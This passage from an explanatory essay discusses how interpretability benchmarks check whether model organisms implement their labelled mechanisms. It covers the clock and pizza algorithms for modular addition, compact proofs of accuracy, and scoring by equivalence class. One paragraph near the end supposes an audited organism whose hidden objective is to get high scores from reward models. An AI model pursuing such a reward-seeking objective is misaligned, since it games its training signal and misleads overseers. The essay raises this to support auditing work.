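None of these tests is conclusive. Two directions at right angles could still interact later in the network, and the 0.3-point drop, though small, is larger than the typical drop from removing random dimensions. Later layers could also have compensated for the removal, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The third test seems the most useful for designers because it provides a control with a known answer. A designer can repeat the search with the same kind of map, but for a variable that the network does not need. If that search also succeeds, the original success is weak evidence about the network.

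Requiring the map to generalise may not catch these cases. A lookup table fails on new names because it has no entries for them, but a direction that separates men from women probably works on many nouns outside the search. A designer who restricts the map further, by requiring it to be linear, could reject a correct label, because researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a way no linear map can read.

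### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows how hard it can be to say whether two mechanisms are the same. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises one way that a transformer can do this, known as the clock algorithm:

1. Turn each number into a rotation.
2. Add the two rotations, using a trigonometric identity.
3. Rotate back by each possible answer in turn, to give each one a score.

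On a 12-hour clock, 8 is a rotation of 240° and 6 is a rotation of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some networks prefer a different method, the pizza algorithm. This also places the numbers on a circle, but works from the midpoint between them. If the two numbers are at angles α and β, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|. Doubling the midpoint's direction therefore gives the position of the sum. Here are four sums that all equal 2:

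| Sum | Clock: total rotation, ignoring full turns | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 60° | 210° | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 60° | 210° | 0.50 |
| 11 + 3 | 60° | 30° | 0.50 |

Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same position as the 60° from doubling 30°. The method fails when the two numbers being added are exactly opposite each other. The midpoints for 8 + 2 and 7 + 1 are both at the centre, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 10 from a sum of 8. The networks in these studies avoid this by adding modulo a prime number, where no two numbers are opposite, and by combining several circles on which the numbers have different spacings.

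A test that checks only the final answers can't distinguish two networks that are always right, but a test that checks the scores behind the answers can. On a single circle, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer the same score for all four sums, while the pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer falls as the midpoint gets closer to the centre. A designer can compare the scores for sums with the same total but different gaps between the numbers, or swap the internal value between 7 + 7 and 9 + 5 and see whether the score changes.

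*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switch sharply between the clock and pizza algorithms as their width and attention strength change, and that they often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. A label that is correct for one network can therefore be wrong for a slightly wider one, and a single label may describe only part of what a network does.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by both 3 and 4. A prime such as 59 can't be split exactly in this way, but a network can do it approximately. In one pizza network, a group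 of neurons responded most strongly to numbers about 3.93 apart, which is 59 divided by 15. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups select one number. Groups in a clock network did the same, and after the researchers reordered the inputs, the pizza neurons looked just like simpler neurons.

This is good evidence for a shared description, but it doesn't show that the clock and pizza labels were wrong. The same work acknowledges that the networks differ at a lower level. The description "narrows the answer down with approximate remainders" can be true of both networks while "adds the rotations" is true of only one. Whether they use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is, as with the two ways of computing h.

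A benchmark that labels a network "clock" should therefore specify what that label excludes. For that network, the answer "approximate remainders" is correct but less specific, and "pizza" is wrong. Scoring both as mismatches would hide this difference.

The example also shows how easily alternatives can be ruled out too soon. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives its highest verdict to the explanation of one modular-addition network. It argues that alternatives are effectively excluded because nothing would explain the waves in the weights unless the network used them to compute. But the clock and pizza algorithms both use the same kind of waves to place numbers on circles, so finding them in the first layer can't show which algorithm the network uses. The evidence about how that network combines the numbers is more specific, so the verdict may well be right even though this argument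 for it is weak.

### Ranking rival accounts by what they can prove

Another way to compare mechanisms is to see how much each one helps prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. In the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a researcher writes a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, then proves that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. The proof has to hold for any network of that type, including those that don't use the supposed mechanism, so a wrong account of the mechanism can weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

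The researcher scores the result on tightness and length. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. If a network is right 99% of the time and the proof guarantees 90%, its tightness is about 0.91. Length is the amount of computation the program needs.

A program can return zero as the guaranteed accuracy of every network, which takes no work but is uninformative. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without requiring anyone to understand the mechanism. A good explanation should do better than a compromise between these two methods. For addition modulo 113, running every pair of numbers takes 12,769 checks. If it could be established from the weights that a network's scores depended only on the sum, 113 checks would be enough. Real networks match such a description only approximately, so the program also has to allow for the largest error that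 the mismatch could cause.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this method to settle a disagreement about how networks combine elements of a group, such as different ways of reordering four objects. Given two reorderings, a network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Some earlier researchers thought the networks multiply matrices that represent the reorderings, and others thought they sort the reorderings into sets called cosets. The paper proposed an account meant to reconcile the two, turned it and the earlier accounts into proofs, and found that its own gave tighter guarantees with less computation.

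This is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on choosing swaps or searching for a map, and no lookup table can inflate the score without making the program longer. It also rewards an account for covering more of the network. But it has limits as a check on a label:

- It proves something about accuracy. Two accounts that give equally tight and equally short proofs remain tied, even if they name different intermediate variables.
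- It tells the designer little about small domains. In the a, b, c example, running all eight inputs proves perfect accuracy at almost no cost, so the proof has nothing to gain from either h or g and k.
- A weak guarantee doesn't refute an account. The proof has to assume the worst about every small error, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice.

A short, tight proof based on the intended mechanism is therefore strong evidence that the mechanism captures something real about the weights. Such a proof is most useful alongside swaps and ablation, particularly for organisms that have too many possible inputs to test completely but are simple enough in structure to analyse.

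### Do known-answer organisms only move the uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about what these problems mean for benchmarks built from model organisms. On the view behind InterpBench, a known-answer organism replaces many open questions about a method with a single question, whether the organism is realistic enough. Researchers can work on that question, and they can build better organisms if the first ones aren't good enough.

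Critics reply that the uncertainty has only moved from the method to the organism. A designer who trains a network in an ordinary way can't be sure that it learned the intended algorithm, and if the designer forces it to, the forcing or the algorithm itself may make the network unlike the ones people care about. These critics don't reject known-answer tests, but they think a rising score on such a benchmark needs further scrutiny before researchers treat it as progress.

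The critics are right that both problems occur. In the compressed-computation case, ordinary training produced a network whose supposed ground truth was probably wrong. InterpBench's strict training produced networks with unusually small gradients, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. But moving the uncertainty to the organism can still reduce it. Researchers found the problem with compressed computation because the network was small, the claim was specific, and they could retrain the network with different amounts of mixing. They couldn't have done the same with a claim about a large commercial model. Checking an organism is also useful for every method later tested on it.

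How much doubt a benchmark can tolerate depends on what its users want to know. Suppose each method either recovers an organism's mechanism or doesn't, and at most a share q of the labels are wrong. A wrong label can cause one method's correct answer to be marked wrong and another's wrong answer to be marked correct, so the measured gap between two methods can differ from the true gap by at most 2q. If 5% of the labels are wrong, those errors alone could produce a lead of 3 percentage points on the benchmark's organisms, but not a lead of more than 10.

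This calculation supports using known-answer organisms to detect large differences between methods, but it supports the critics on small differences. It also gives the designer a reason to estimate q, for example by running the full set of checks on a random sample of the organisms. The calculation doesn't address realism. Even with perfect labels, a method's lead on small, specially trained networks may not carry over to a large language model, and better checks on the organism can't establish whether it will.

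The two sides are also partly discussing different uses. Compiled networks are good for finding errors in a method's code or assumptions. More naturally trained organisms are better for estimating how a method will perform elsewhere, but their labels need more evidence. Using both makes the dilemma less severe, because if a method does well on the compiled networks and badly on the more natural ones, the designer knows to look at the differences between them, including the labels.

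### Being right up to an equivalence class

Some of the uncertainty about which mechanism the model implements might not matter. If several mechanisms pass every check, a benchmark could give a method full marks for reporting any of them.

This is fair for the two ways of computing h if the label says only that the network computes (a AND b), because a method that reports h has found everything the label claims. If the method also reports the extra neuron e, the designer can't justify raising or lowering its score until someone checks for that neuron.

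Giving credit for any mechanism in the class is less fair when the class is large because the designer ran too few tests. After behavioural tests alone, the class for the a, b, c example contains h, g and k, and every other mechanism with the same truth table. A method could get full marks by copying out the table without looking inside the network. One swap would have ruled out the g and k mechanism, so a method that reported it would get credit only because the designer didn't run that swap.

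Not knowing which mechanism an organism implements is most serious when the candidates could behave differently on untested inputs. Suppose an organism either has the objective of getting high scores from reward models or has a list of habits that produce the same answers on every prompt tried so far. Treating these as equivalent would defeat the purpose of an audit, because people want to know the objective to predict what the model will do on new prompts.

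Scoring by class also requires a way to decide whether an unexpected answer belongs to the class. The designer can test the method's proposed mechanism with the same swaps, ablations and held-out inputs as the original label, and give credit if it passes. This would avoid penalizing a method that found a better description than the designer's. But Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that many poor answers could also pass, especially if each answer can use its own alignment map. The method's map should therefore be subject to the same restrictions as the designer's.

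Passing can't be the only requirement either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one, so a method that returned the whole network would pass every test. The benchmark needs to require an answer at a stated level of detail, or give more credit for shorter answers that predict the results equally well, as the compact proofs do.
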